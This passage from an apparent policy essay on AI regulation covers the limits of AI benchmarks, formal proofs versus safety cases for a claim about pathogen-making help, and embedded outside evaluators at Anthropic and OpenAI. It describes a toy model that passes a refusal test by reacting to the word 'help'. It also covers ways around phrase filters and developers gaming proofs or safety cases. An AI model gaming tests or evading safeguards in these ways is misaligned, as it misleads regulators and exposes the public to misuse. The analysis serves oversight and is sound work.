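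The summary does not mention formal proof or any other standard of evidence. The agency would have to choose one, so the bill could lead to either a prescriptive or a goal-based rule.

The ban would stop a developer from building superintelligence even with the kind of safety proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want. But someone would still have to establish which systems it covers, and the definition includes any that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a better prompt or a little more training may bring the ability out.

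### Crash tests and benchmarks

All these arrangements are likely to rely heavily on tests. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that AI tests cannot do for a regulator what crash tests do.

Regulators can generalise from tests of cars and drugs because a causal theory connects what they have tested to what they haven't. If a car protects its passengers in one crash test at 50 kilometres an hour, the regulator can infer that it should also protect them at lower speeds, because force equals mass times acceleration and a gentler stop puts less force on the car. If body weight affects how a drug works, researchers recruit patients of different weights so that they can learn something about future patients of similar weight. Nobody has a comparable theory for a neural network, which may rely on any pattern that happened to be useful in training.

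Their example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. The regulator writes six test questions, and by accident all the dangerous ones contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A model that simply refuses whenever it sees "help" gets full marks, but it will answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". More questions would remove this accident, but a model could still pass without being safe, because developers keep adjusting their models until they pass.

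Regulators approve some drugs whose workings scientists barely understand, because a random sample can support a conclusion without much theory, provided future cases resemble the sample. The same reasoning applies to AI models. If a model handles a random sample of 3,000 typical requests without a failure, its failure rate on typical requests is probably below one in 1,000. Tests are therefore good evidence about ordinary use, but poor evidence about how a model will respond to someone who keeps searching for a request that makes it fail.

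Stanovsky and colleagues also doubt that verification can fill the gap. They note that even proving that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The result matters less than it seems, because a simple filter could capitalise the letters.

They propose two tiers instead. In high-risk uses, a person would have to oversee every decision, however well the model scored, and low-risk products would carry warning labels. Neither tier requires evidence about the model. Human oversight could work for a medical device, if the overseer doesn't become what Stanovsky and colleagues call a "rubber stamp", but nobody can review every answer from a popular chatbot.

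The EU code, which came out six months later, partly allows for that criticism. It requires open-ended testing and a safety margin for abilities the tests missed. But without a theory of how models generalise, developers have little basis for deciding how large the margin should be.

### One claim, as a theorem and as a safety case

A developer might claim that "this model will not give an untrained person decisive help in making a pathogen". Large developers already have to consider a similar question, because California and New York both count expert-level help with biological weapons as a source of catastrophic risk.

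#### As a theorem

A proof needs a definition of every term. Let *p*(*u*) be the chance that person *u* succeeds using other sources, and *p*(*u*, *c*) the chance after a conversation *c* with the model. If "decisive" means a rise of more than one in 1,000, the claim becomes:

*p*(*u*, *c*) − *p*(*u*) ≤ 0.001, for every untrained person *u* and every conversation *c*

With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so computing power is a problem. The bigger problem is that nobody has the function *p*, which would have to describe how reading a text changes what a person can do in a laboratory. Doctors can measure how fast patients clear a drug, but researchers can't responsibly measure the effect of a text by letting volunteers try to make a pathogen.

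A developer that must deliver a proof anyway will look for something easier to prove, and could comply without making anyone safer. It could prove, for example, that no reply contains a phrase from a forbidden list. A filter can guarantee that, and a computer can check the proof, but the model could still give the same help in other words, in another language or over several conversations. The developer could also define "decisive help" as complete instructions in a single reply, and prove that the model never gives those.

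Some narrower proofs would be useful. The developer could prove that every reply passes through a safety classifier before it reaches the user, or that only approved scientists can log in to a version with fewer safeguards. These are properties of ordinary software, and proving them would rule out some ways around the safeguards, but it wouldn't show that the classifier makes the right decision.

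#### As a safety case

A safety case can use two main arguments. One is inability, meaning that the model lacks the knowledge to help someone cause harm. The other is that safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account bans, stop people from getting the harmful help the model could give.

A developer might offer evidence of inability from an uplift study, one of the possible tests Samwald and colleagues list. Untrained volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task, some with the model and some without. If none of 100 volunteers with the model succeeds, their true chance of success could still be about 3%, because a group with that chance would produce no successes about one time in 20. Ruling out a chance of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 volunteers. The developer would also have to argue that the harmless task is as hard as the real one.

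As models become more capable, the safety argument has to rely more on safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues give a worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Their hypothetical developer has testers try to get around the safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. It then uses the estimate in a mathematical model of how much the extra effort would deter misuse. After release, the developer keeps updating the result so it can respond quickly to new threats.

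A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows the reasoning:

- Each year 200 people try to misuse the model in this way.
- Without safeguards, it would raise each person's chance of success by one in 1,000, or 0.2 extra successes a year on average.
- The safeguards stop 95% of these people, which leaves 0.01 a year, or one a century.

If a published workaround means the safeguards stop only half, the figure rises to 0.1 a year, or one a decade. The safety case therefore depends on whether the testers were as skilled and persistent as real attackers, and on how quickly the developer notices a published workaround.

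Assurance researchers have found gaps in arguments of this kind. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied an established assurance method to a case about cyber misuse and found it hard to quantify confidence in its conclusion. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that a case should cover the whole system and its social setting, not just the model. For pathogens, that could include whether DNA suppliers screen their orders. The EU code asks developers to consider the surrounding software, but it applies to models, not complete systems.

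A developer can also produce a safety case that shows little, by hiring weak testers or setting its risk tiers so high that no current model reaches them. Both American state laws exclude risks from information that is available in similar form elsewhere, so a developer might argue that everything its model outputs is already public. But a novice may get decisive help from a model that gathers scattered public facts and corrects mistakes, and it is unclear whether the exclusion covers that kind of help.

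A competent reviewer could object to any of these moves, whereas a proof checker would accept the list of forbidden phrases. But the reviewer needs to see the evidence, and someone has to act on the objection.

### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It described the arrangement that month in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these reviewers with the independent safety auditor under 00-55.

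| | 00-55 auditor | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The supplier's safety work, and subcontractors' work only if their contracts allowed it | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Independence | From a separate organisation | From a separate organisation; Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | From separate organisations; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
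| Power to stop a release | Indirect, because the ministry could refuse the software | None known | None known |

METR's staff may have better access than many defence auditors, some of whom looked only at processes. METR's staff can also tell the public what they find, which was not part of the auditor's defined role. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

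The AI reviewers have less power to enforce their findings. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change. Anthropic can still release a model after METR publishes a damaging report on it.

California's attorney general could still use such a report as evidence of a misleading statement if it contradicted what a company had told the public about catastrophic risk. The report could also be evidence that the company had broken its own framework, which gives the reviewers a definite standard to check against.

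No known law requires either arrangement, so the companies could presumably narrow or end them. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required third-party auditors, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California requires large developers only to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, and a developer could lawfully report that it involved none.

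The EU code offers outside evaluators more protection. Developers that sign it agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. But under the code, too, the developer first decides whether a model's risks are acceptable.
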